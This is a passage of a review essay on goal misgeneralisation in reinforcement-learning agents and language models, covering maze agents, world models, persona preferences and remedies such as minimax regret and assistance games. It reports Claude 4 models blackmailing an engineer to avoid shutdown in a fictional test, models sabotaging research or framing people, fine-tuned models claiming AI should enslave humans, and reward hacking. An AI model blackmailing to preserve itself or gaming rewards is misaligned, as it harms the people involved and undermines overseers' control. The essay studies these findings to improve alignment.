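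The robots' instructions specified what to do, and the new critic helped them learn to do it, so this result is not evidence about wrong goals. A richer signal of this kind also wouldn't have helped the corridor robot learn whether to pursue mugs or red things, since every extra image would have shown a red mug. Learning about goals doesn't have to be sparse either, because hindsight relabelling lets an agent learn something about reaching a goal from almost every step.

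*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes a stronger version of the argument, based on the breadth of the training signal rather than its amount. Almost any training makes a model more capable. If developers meant to train a model to memorise weather data but gave it Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, it would do badly on the weather but still learn a lot. Even cheating on a well-guarded test takes skill, so learning to cheat also makes a model more capable. But a model acquires the desire its developers intended only from a signal designed to produce it.

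The post adds that an imperfect signal may select against the intended desire. A model with something like human empathy might spend part of its training wondering whether solving ten million calculus problems is worthwhile, and training would then favour a model without such doubts. If so, the agent has the wrong desire before it meets anything new, and calling this a failure of transfer would be misleading.

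### Why value estimates memorise their surroundings

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) begins with two levels of a game called Ninja. Both open with the same scene, apart from the background, and the correct move in both is to go right. The agent gets a reward of 10 at the end of each level, which it reaches in 24 steps in one and 50 in the other. With a discount factor of 0.99, the opening scene is therefore worth about 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one.

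The agent can see only part of the level, so nothing in the opening scene shows how long the level is. To output 7.9 for one level and 6.1 for another, the value function has to recognise each level, for example by its black or blue background. Recognising old levels doesn't help in a new one. In many agents, the policy and the value function share most of one network, so the policy can come to depend on the background too.

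Raileanu and Fergus gave the policy and the value function separate networks. Earlier attempts had failed because the policy network learned too little from its own signal, so Raileanu and Fergus also trained it to predict the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better the action is than what the agent would usually do. The advantage of going right depends much less on how far away the end of the level is than the value does.

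They tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels, training on 200 levels per game. On a scale where a standard algorithm, PPO, scores 100, the new agent scored 162 on unfamiliar levels, and 164 with a further change that discouraged the policy network from encoding how far through a level the agent was. The best previous method in the comparison scored 152, although it beat both versions of the new agent on the training levels. On four games, they also compared a version that had separate networks but predicted value instead of the advantage. It did worse on new levels, so separating the networks doesn't account for the gain by itself.

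*Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later also found that value networks memorise, and reduced the problem by updating the critic less often and on more experience each time. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found that, compared with a shared network, a separate actor encoded 20 per cent less information about which training level the agent was in, but a separate critic encoded 35 per cent more.

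They also proved a bound on the gap between an agent's average return on its training levels and on all levels:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\; I(Z_A; L)}$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $I(Z_A;L)$ is the information in the actor's network about which level the actor is in, and values lie between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. In a game with 200 training levels and returns of up to 10, the gap is at most 2 if the network contains one nat of this information (about 1.4 bits), at most 0.63 if it contains a tenth of a nat, and zero if it contains none.

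However, value information doesn't always harm the actor. Two algorithms that deliberately train it into the actor generalise better than PPO. Garcin and colleagues found that this worked when the training batches were large and varied, and such batches probably favour facts about value that hold in every level. Even when the actor and critic are separate networks, the critic still influences which actions training reinforces, and so which experience the agent collects.

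A recent criticism affects how we interpret all Procgen scores. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) compares agents with random play. On new levels, one policy scored 5.1 times as much as random play when it drew its actions from its probabilities, but less than random play when it always took its most probable action. Nine of the eleven codebases the study examined draw actions from the probabilities without any explicit choice to do so. Methods tested under the same rule for choosing actions remain comparable, but the size of the gap between training and new levels is hard to interpret unless researchers also report that rule and the score for random play.

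The Ninja agent's problem is almost entirely one of belief. Reaching the end is worth 10 in every level, but the distance to the end varies, and that distance is a matter of fact. Since a value combines belief and desire, a memorised belief about distance is enough to make the value wrong. These experiments therefore explain why agents misjudge value in new places, but not why an agent would want the wrong thing.

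### World models also fail on new combinations

So far, world models have looked like the part that transfers. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on eight new tasks. In Push-T, one of the original tasks, an agent pushes a block into a target position. In the variant Avoid-T, it has to move around without touching the block. The training recordings contain all the positions and actions in the new tasks, but often not together.

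Each world model learned only from recordings of the original task. A planner then used the model to simulate several hundred sequences of actions and picked the one that ended closest to a goal the researchers had supplied. The agent therefore could not have learned the wrong goal, so any failure had to come from the world model or from how the planner used it.

The table gives success rates for LeWorldModel, which learns from images, and for a similar predictor that receives the true positions of everything:

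| Task | Involves handling the object | From images | From true positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | Yes | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Avoid-T | No | 27.3% | 100% |
| Stack-T | Yes | 46.0% | 70.7% |
| Insert-Peg (training task) | Yes | 26.7% | 74.0% |
| Avoid-Peg | No | 28.0% | 92.0% |
| Extract-Peg | Yes | 6.0% | 16.7% |

When given the true positions instead of images, the agents could still move freely but had trouble handling objects in new ways. Much of the failure on Avoid-T therefore came from the images. The results also varied between models. A model that had learned to infer which action led from one image to the next kept its success rate of about 85 per cent on Avoid-T, but its rate fell to 32 per cent on Stack-T.

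Part of the reason may be that the recordings came from agents with a goal. If an agent follows policy $\pi$, the transitions in its recordings follow

$$T^\pi(s' \mid s) = \int T(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,da$$

where $T$ describes how the world really responds to each action. A network can predict these recordings well by learning $T^\pi$ and ignoring the action. For example, if the corridor robot drives left in every recording, a model can learn that the next image is always a bit further left. Ask that model what would happen if the robot drove right, and it may still predict an image further left. Nam and colleagues found signs of this by changing the action while keeping the state fixed. The predictions changed less in places where the recorded agents had nearly always acted in the same way.

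Such a model transfers badly to new goals because the previous agent's desires have become part of the model's beliefs about the world. This counts against the idea that beliefs are naturally neutral and reusable while desires are tied to their training. The model that Letcher and colleagues recovered did work for new goals, but they had trained the original agent on several goals and didn't introduce any unfamiliar contact with objects.

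The AnyGoal results are no evidence that desires transfer well. None of these systems had to learn a goal.

### Do capabilities or values generalise further?

AI safety researchers have a related dispute about capabilities, which include skills and planning as well as beliefs. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares expects capabilities to generalise further than alignment, meaning an AI's tendency to pursue what its developers intended. He argues that systems learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many kinds of training, because those lessons all follow from a simple underlying logic. He compares this to a well that systems slide into from many directions. Systems in the well can still have different goals, and nothing pulls them towards the goal their developers chose.

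Soares's main example is evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. Humans can now reason about genetic fitness, but they still eat for pleasure and use contraception. Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities generalise far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. He doesn't think a model's correct answers to moral questions are much evidence against this, because a model can know the right answer without acting on it.

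Soares bases his prediction on a loose analogy with one historical case, evolution. He acknowledges that evolution had no foresight and couldn't change its methods to prepare for contraception, whereas developers can anticipate problems and adjust. He also admits that most of the advance evidence he expects is already available, so sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge questions whether an agent is best seen as a general intelligence with a goal attached. Model-free agents don't search through plans, and they need to learn only what bears on their reward. This lets them run quickly and with little compute, but a policy that is excellent for one reward may be useless for another. On this view, agents vary in how far their model is separate from their goal, and few practical systems come close to complete separation. The corridor robot's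 beliefs and desires may then be no easier to separate than the knowledge and purpose in a habit, in which case it may not make sense to ask which transfers better.

The CoinRun agent suggests a reply to Millidge. It was model-free, and nobody had given it a separate goal, yet it kept its ability to run and jump while heading for the wrong place. Soares's argument requires only that an agent can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal, which can happen even if its network doesn't separate skill from goal. But Millidge's point does count against explanations that assume a clean world model that stays intact in a new situation.

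Millidge also argues that values may generalise further than capabilities, because judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. I can tell that a bridge has collapsed without being able to build one. Likewise, the corridor robot's desire would have transferred without its skill if it recognised a mug behind a kind of door it couldn't open, which might happen.

This is plausible for the ability to recognise what is good, but an agent may recognise a mug and still head for the ball. The argument is strongest for agents that choose plans by scoring their imagined results, because their judgements steer their actions. Even for these agents, the scores have to be right for the strange outcomes a capable planner can find.

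Part of the disagreement is about what "generalise" means. Millidge mostly addresses whether a desire, intended or not, keeps working in a wider range of situations than the agent's skills do, while Soares mostly addresses whether training produces the desire that the developers intended. In CoinRun, the desire to "go right" worked in every level, so it generalised as well as any skill, but it was not the one the developers intended.

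OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* offers some direct evidence on how far trained dispositions transfer. Midtraining is a stage between a language model's general training and its final adjustments, and in this study it used documents that portray AI as aligned or misaligned. The choice of documents affected the model's behaviour on tests close to that material, but models trained on the two kinds of documents behaved much the same in realistic chats and agent tasks. This is a clear case of a trained disposition failing to transfer, though we can't tell from the result whether facts taught in the same way would have transferred further.

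### What a fair comparison would measure

A fair test would give the same agent a belief and a desire that are equally open to misinterpretation, then put it where the training patterns behind both no longer hold. Developers could train the corridor robot in buildings where every mug and every locked door is red. In a new building, they would offer it a red ball and a blue mug, and two routes, one through an unlocked red door and one through a locked blue door.

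At first, the robot has no evidence that anything has changed. If it heads for the ball about as often as it avoids the red door, underdetermination affects beliefs and desires alike. The experimenters then open the red door in front of it and let it reach the ball. If it now uses red doors but still goes for balls, beliefs and desires differ in how they are corrected. The experimenters would have to run this second stage twice, once with the robot still receiving reward and once without, because the argument predicts a difference mainly when there is no reward.

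The training would also need to be equally varied. The experimenters could break each pattern in the same small share of attempts, say 2 per cent, and test whether the robot needs more exceptions to learn what a mug is worth than to learn which doors are locked. They should compare both results with those of a robot that moves at random and one trained in the new building, since a score of 80 per cent may be excellent on one measure and poor on the other.

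The door is locked or unlocked regardless of what the designers wanted, but the ball is the wrong choice only because they wanted mugs. The experimenters would still have to state the intended goal beforehand, and the robot would need to have had some way of learning it.

No one seems to have published an experiment of this kind. Nam and colleagues changed the goals but gave the new ones to the planner, so they measured only how well world models transfer. Brown and Young measured what their agents wanted but not what they believed. Langosco and colleagues showed that an agent's skills can transfer when its goal does not, but their agents had far more varied practice with the skills than with the goal.

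## Do language models trained by reinforcement show the same pattern?

Unlike the maze agents, which started with random weights and learned what to pursue from reward, a language model learns a great deal before it receives any reward. In *pretraining*, its developers train a network to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Predicting the next line of a detective story requires some understanding of how locks work and why people lie, so the network learns about human motives as well as the physical world. In *fine-tuning*, the developers continue training on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant gives good answers. They usually also use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for giving answers that people prefer or for completing tasks.

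Unlike Letcher and colleagues' simulated arm, a language model can also receive any goal that someone can describe in words. This makes it harder to tell which of the model's goals came from training and which came from the prompt.

### Instructions, personas and learned desires

Suppose a language model controls the corridor robot, and its user types "fetch the red mug". If the robot fetches the mug, it may just be following the instruction, in which case it would have fetched a ball if asked to.

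The model may also be acting in character. Developers train it to write what a helpful assistant would write, and this character, or *persona*, has preferences of its own. A prompt can replace this persona with another, such as a lazy butler who would leave the mug where it is.

Or training may have given the model a preference for red mugs that persists regardless of the prompt. This would most closely match the maze agents' preference for crosses.

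An experimenter can vary the instruction and the persona and see which behaviour stays the same. But the explanations overlap, since a model follows instructions only because of its training, which also produces its default persona. Writing the desire down, as text-based BDI agents do, doesn't solve this, because the language model that processes the text still has its own tendencies.

### Goals and beliefs in a text maze

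*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B in grid mazes. The model saw the whole grid as text, with one token per square, and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The share of its moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3 per cent in the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent in the largest, and from 100 per cent in open grids to 66.6 per cent in those with the most walls.

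Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit like the CoinRun agent's tendency to go right.

Keys affected the model's behaviour even when they were useless. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Another set of grids had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model collected that key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of attempts on these grids, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grids without the key.

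Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt asked it only to reach the goal square, so its attraction to the key may be a learned desire, like that of the agent that hoarded keys. Another possible explanation is that the model falsely believed it would need the key later.

When the model makes a wrong move, it may be pursuing something else or may be mistaken about where things are. To separate the two, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activity just before it began to reason. A small neural network identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. On the grids where it did best, it identified 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but missed many walls.

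The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. By this measure, more than half of the model's apparent failures to pursue the goal came from false beliefs about the grid.

This verdict depends on the probe's accuracy. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87 per cent of the model's moves were optimal in the real grid but only 82.5 per cent were optimal on the decoded map, so the model probably had information that the probe missed. A wrong move can also fit an imprecise map by luck, especially in open spaces, where two of the four moves are often equally good. In grids with few walls, 88.4 per cent of the wrong moves fitted the decoded map, compared with 37.4 per cent in mazes with only one route to the goal, where a lucky match is less likely.

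Arghal and colleagues also replaced the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or just before the answer. Editing a single layer at the kind of position they had probed had no effect. The evidence that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves is therefore much weaker than the evidence that the Sokoban agent used its stored plan.

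The model's activity also contained some information about its future moves. A decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time using activity from before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent using activity from afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It predicted five moves in a row only 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. For sequences this long, it did better with the activity from before the reasoning. The model may start with a rough plan and then concentrate on the next move, but the experiment didn't test whether it commits to the plan.

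### Estimates of success and estimates of preference

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for something like a value function inside language models. They treat the value of a partly written answer as the chance that the finished answer will be correct. Using temporal-difference learning, they trained a probe to predict this value from a layer's activity. The probe worked about as well after they removed its least important inputs, leaving fewer than 1 per cent of the layer's units. They call these "value neurons". A similarly small set, which they call "dopamine neurons", tracks how much each paragraph of an answer raises or lowers the chance of success. One of these peaked when the model found a crucial step, and another dipped when the model made a logical mistake.

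To test whether the model needs its value neurons, the researchers set the top 1 per cent of them to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent over four layers. Setting the same number of randomly chosen units to zero left accuracy at 74.6 per cent. They also tested factual recall with the value neurons in one of these layers set to zero, and it hardly changed.

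Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, because the value neurons may overlap with units with unusually large activity, and silencing those could disrupt the model for other reasons. Silencing may also harm performance more on maths problems than on factual questions because maths problems take many steps, and an error at any step can make the answer wrong.

These estimates are closer to beliefs than to desires. Every correct answer is worth the same, so the value depends only on the probability of being right. A model could represent that probability accurately without being disposed to pursue a correct answer.

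Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, came closer to measuring desire. They repeatedly let a model choose which of two tasks to complete, drawing on 6,000 tasks that ranged from maths problems to harmful requests. They gave each task a score that best explained the model's choices, much as Brown and Young did for coloured shapes, and trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activity. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. Probes trained on a separate network that encodes the content of a text did worse, so the original probe probably relied on more than the topic of each task.

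The probe corresponds to a direction in the model's activity. When the researchers pushed Gemma's activity along this direction for one task and against it for the other, they could move the probability that it chose the first task from about 1 per cent to 99 per cent. Pushing in a random direction had no effect.

Changing the persona changed which tasks scored higher along the direction. With no persona prompt, Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. The text-encoding network's scores didn't reverse. The probe also predicted the evil character's choices, with a correlation of 0.24, even though that character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. The direction therefore seems to work more like a scale that several personas share,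 each with its own ranking, than like a desire for particular things.

Gilg and colleagues report that pushing along the direction can make the model choose a task that conflicts with its persona prompt. This shows that the direction can override an instruction, which is evidence against the idea that the scale merely reflects what the prompt asks for. But an artificial push may not reveal what the direction represents in normal use. The direction also separates true statements from false ones, so it may not represent preference alone.

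The result may also depend on the model, since the same kind of push had no comparable effect on Qwen. A probe trained on the ordinary Qwen assistant predicted almost nothing about the preferences of a version fine-tuned into a sadist, and vice versa. But smaller Llama models fine-tuned into different characters did share some preference information. A prompted persona may use the assistant's scale more readily than a fine-tuned one, but there are too few cases to be sure.

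### Narrow training with broad effects

The maze agents' preferences spread to new objects that shared a colour or shape with the old goal. In language models, the effects of training can spread to situations that don't obviously resemble the training examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it.

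As expected, the model wrote insecure code in response to more than 80 per cent of new requests. But it also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans and offered violent advice. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

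Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with others trained slightly differently. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause broad misalignment, and neither did fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests. In the most informative comparison, they fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code, but the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. This model didn't become broadly misaligned either. Since the code was identical, the difference must come from the context, and they suggest that it depends on the assistant's apparent intention in the examples.

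This explanation makes sense given what the model already knows. Someone who secretly puts security flaws in a stranger's program is probably malicious, and pretraining has shown the model many other things that malicious people say. Fine-tuning could then make the model more likely to play such a character without teaching it anything new about harm. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026), supports part of this account. They compared fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, with the originals neuron by neuron, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a model that had been pretrained but not trained as an assistant.

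The harmful behaviour still depended partly on how closely a question resembled the training examples. The researchers trained other models to continue number sequences, using answers from a model that had been told to be evil, which often contained numbers like 666. These models gave the most misaligned answers when the questions had the same format as the training examples. The models trained on insecure code also gave more misaligned answers when they had to format their replies as Python code.

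A change of persona fits these results better than goal misgeneralisation does, and calling this a new desire would be misleading. The CoinRun agent consistently headed for one wrong place, whereas Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". After fine-tuning, GPT-4o also still gave acceptable answers to most of the questions.

These models did not learn from reward either, since fine-tuning trained them to imitate examples. But Betley and colleagues cite other work in which *reward hacking*, or exploiting loopholes to score well, also led to broad misalignment.

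### Good behaviour that did not carry over

Anthropic had the opposite problem with its Claude models, whose good behaviour didn't spread far enough. In one fictional test, Claude reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes tried to blackmail the engineer. Almost all of their training in harmless behaviour had consisted of ordinary chats, while the test let them use tools and act on their own.

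In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried different ways of correcting this in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of scenario, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
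| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of dilemmas with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice was much less like the test than the other examples, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Yet this training worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the test. It also produced the best overall result on a separate automated audit, which covered a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits, so developers who relied on the test alone would have wrongly thought they had fixed a general problem.

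Claude drafted each reply in the examples and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training, so the subject of the advice doesn't explain why the training worked.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right can teach more than demonstrating it. As in the red-mug problem, an example in which an AI declines to blackmail someone fits both a general respect for people and a narrow habit of avoiding blackmail. A good explanation rules out more of these alternatives than the example alone does.

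Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing the values their developers intended them to have, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. In OpenAI's midtraining study, however, the documents made little difference in realistic chats.

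Kutasov and colleagues think something similar explains the blackmail. They argue that when training in good behaviour doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. When the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail.

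This resembles the persistence of early goals in Brown and Young's maze agents, but the language model may have retained something closer to a belief than a goal. The stories changed the model's predictions about what an AI would do. Because a language model produces its behaviour partly by predicting what its character would do, a belief about the character can function as a desire.

Reinforcement learning didn't undo these improvements. Kutasov and colleagues took several versions of a smaller Claude model, some trained on the constitutional documents and some not, and trained them further with rewards for harmless behaviour. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage. This is reassuring about rewards for harmlessness, but it doesn't show that the improvement would survive rewards that encourage cheating. The researchers say their methods wouldn't prevent reward hacking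 in that case.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the team's general assessment, not the result of a single experiment. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasons may reveal less about what it is pursuing.

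Even a model that has learned its developers' values well may not apply them to itself. Models trained on the constitution gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", and Kutasov and colleagues found the same difference in Claude Opus 4.5. Part of what these models had learned was how a character called Claude would answer, and they didn't always answer as that character.

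## Which changes to training make learned goals transfer better?

Shuffling partners helped the landmark agents work with new ones, and training on the reasons for good behaviour helped Claude in unfamiliar dilemmas. Researchers have also proposed more general remedies, which are to choose training situations that expose a wrong goal, build agents that stay uncertain about their goal, or let agents keep revising their desires after training.

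Choosing training situations has the best direct evidence of reducing goal misgeneralisation, although that evidence comes from small mazes. Agents that are uncertain about their goal have worked on a larger scale, including with human players, but mostly in tests of a different ability. Continued revision is supported only by arguments, not by experiments.

### Training where the agent falls furthest short

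Suppose 99 per cent of the corridor robot's training episodes contain a red mug, and the other 1 per cent contain a white mug and a red ball. Ignoring delays, reaching the mug earns a reward of 1. A robot that chases red things earns 1 in the red-mug episodes and nothing in the others, so its average is 0.99. Training rarely finds the best policy. If it can end with any policy whose average is within 1 per cent of the best, it may produce this robot, which would earn nothing in a building where all the mugs are white and all the balls are red.

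*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes training on *regret* instead. Regret is the gap between what a policy $\pi$ earns in a situation $\theta$ and what the best policy would earn there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

The red-chasing robot has a regret of 0 in ordinary episodes and 1 in the rare episodes with a white mug and a red ball. An opponent who saw the robot's policy and picked episodes to maximise its regret would pick the rare ones every time, raising the robot's average regret from 0.01 to 1. To keep its regret low against this opponent, the robot has to go for mugs.

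The paper proves both points in general. If the share of revealing situations is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, at least one acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal. A policy that comes within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret also comes within $\epsilon$ of the best return, in any mix of situations the opponent could have chosen. The first result shows that ordinary training can fail, not that it must, since the network's biases may still favour mugs. The second assumes that the agent can see the whole situation. The corridor robot can't, so even the best policy sometimes picks the wrong room, and the guarantee is weaker.

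An opponent that minimised reward could wall off the mug and teach the robot nothing. An opponent that maximised regret would gain nothing by doing this, because regret is zero when no policy could do better. When researchers tried minimising reward in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese, the cheese was out of reach in about 80 per cent of the selected mazes for most training mixes, compared with 18 per cent of ordinary mazes. The resulting agents failed even in ordinary mazes.

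No real training program has a perfect opponent, so the researchers used programs that store 4,096 mazes with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. A simpler program stores only mazes it happens to come across, while a more advanced one also makes small changes to stored mazes. The researchers tested these programs in three games: one where the cheese is usually in the top left-hand corner, one where it is usually on a dish, and the game of keys and chests. The share of mazes that revealed the wrong goal ranged from 0.001 to 10 per cent.

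Ordinary training on random mazes produced agents with the wrong goal until this share reached about 10 per cent in the corner and key games, and about 1 per cent in the dish game. In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 per cent. When the researchers gave the maze-editing program the exact best score for each maze, it performed well in all three games, even at 0.001 per cent.

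Developers usually can't calculate that score. They can instead use the highest score the agent has achieved in the maze, but this underestimates regret if the agent has never done well there. In the key game, where the revealing mazes have few chests, the maze-editing program with this substitute did worse than ordinary training. Some agents also still failed to reach the cheese when it was in certain positions.

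The regret-based methods took about twice as long to train, 80 minutes instead of 40 in the cheese games. Running ordinary training for longer was less effective. In the dish game, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

Developers can use this approach without knowing the wrong goal in advance, but their simulator must be able to produce situations that reveal it. When the training mix contained no mazes that revealed the wrong goal, the method worked only if the program could create them through edits such as moving the cheese. The reward must also be correct in those rare situations. If a faulty detector rewarded the corridor robot for red balls, ignoring a ball would add to its measured regret, and the program would train the robot to chase balls.

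### Keeping the goal uncertain

A designer who has never thought about white mugs can't be relied on to write the right reward for them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, much as de Font-Reaulx treats reward signals as evidence of basic value. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

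$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the list of weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ is the list that expresses what they want, and $\tilde M$ is the training environment. The term $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of the path a robot would take in that environment if it followed $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ is how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each possible $w^*$ given $\tilde w$.

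If every training mug was red, "mugs are worth 1" and "red things are worth 1" explain the designer's choice equally well. If the robot averaged the two rewards, a white mug and a red ball would each be worth 0.5, and it would go to whichever was closer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot plan for the worst case among the likely rewards. A red mug is then worth 1, and the white mug and red ball are each worth 0. The robot goes to a red mug if there is one. Otherwise it has no reason to move, and a designer could program it to ask for help.

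They tested this in a grid world where the training map had only dirt, grass and a target, but 5 per cent of the test map was lava. Their robot avoided lava better than one that took the written reward literally, even when it saw each square as 50 raw numbers with no label for lava. It did less well when a classifier had already sorted the squares into familiar types of terrain. The researchers measured only how often a robot touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. They acknowledge that the same caution would make the robot avoid unexpected things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

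Agents can also learn about the goal from what people do. In an *assistance game*, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an agent share a reward that only the person knows. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built such a game in Minecraft, in which an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. The grid has 1,100 positions and ten types of block, giving more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

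With ordinary reinforcement learning, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. Laidlaw and colleagues separated working out the goal from acting on it. Their network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to train the assistant's policy. In tests with a simulated person and unfamiliar houses, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179.

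It also helped real players finish with fewer actions. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. If the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the others in the same row. Its estimate of the goal changed during use without any change to its weights, so observations could correct its goal much as they correct a belief.

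The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the experiment shows that the assistant can infer new goals of a familiar kind. It doesn't test whether the assistant would keep the right goal if a pattern in its training data no longer held. The method also needs a realistic model of how people build. The best one combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using assistance games to train language models but haven't tried it.

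An agent can consider the right goal and still be too confident in another one to learn from the person. In an example from Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A and puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted B would do that half the time, so if the robot gave A a probability of $b$ beforehand, it now gives A a probability of

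$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ was 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, which also completes B. Whenever $b$ is below one third, the person cannot get A, whatever they do.

The robot can solve this by assuming that the person chose their move partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would do better to put their block on top, because that would leave the robot less uncertain. A block at the side therefore signals that they want A. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result in games where people can signal every goal without any disadvantage to themselves. They tested it only on the block example.

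All these methods also assume that the true goal, or something close to it, is among the candidates. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. If none of the robot's candidate goals involves distance from the table, it will treat the push as evidence for one of them anyway. Uncertainty about which candidate is right doesn't help, because the robot doesn't allow for all of them being wrong.

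Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate how well its best candidate goal explains what the person did. If even that goal explains it badly, the robot should have little confidence in its interpretation. They tested this on a robot arm with seven joints and a small set of possible goals. With a richer set, some goal will fit almost any single push, so the robot may need many corrections before it can tell that no goal in the set fits them all.

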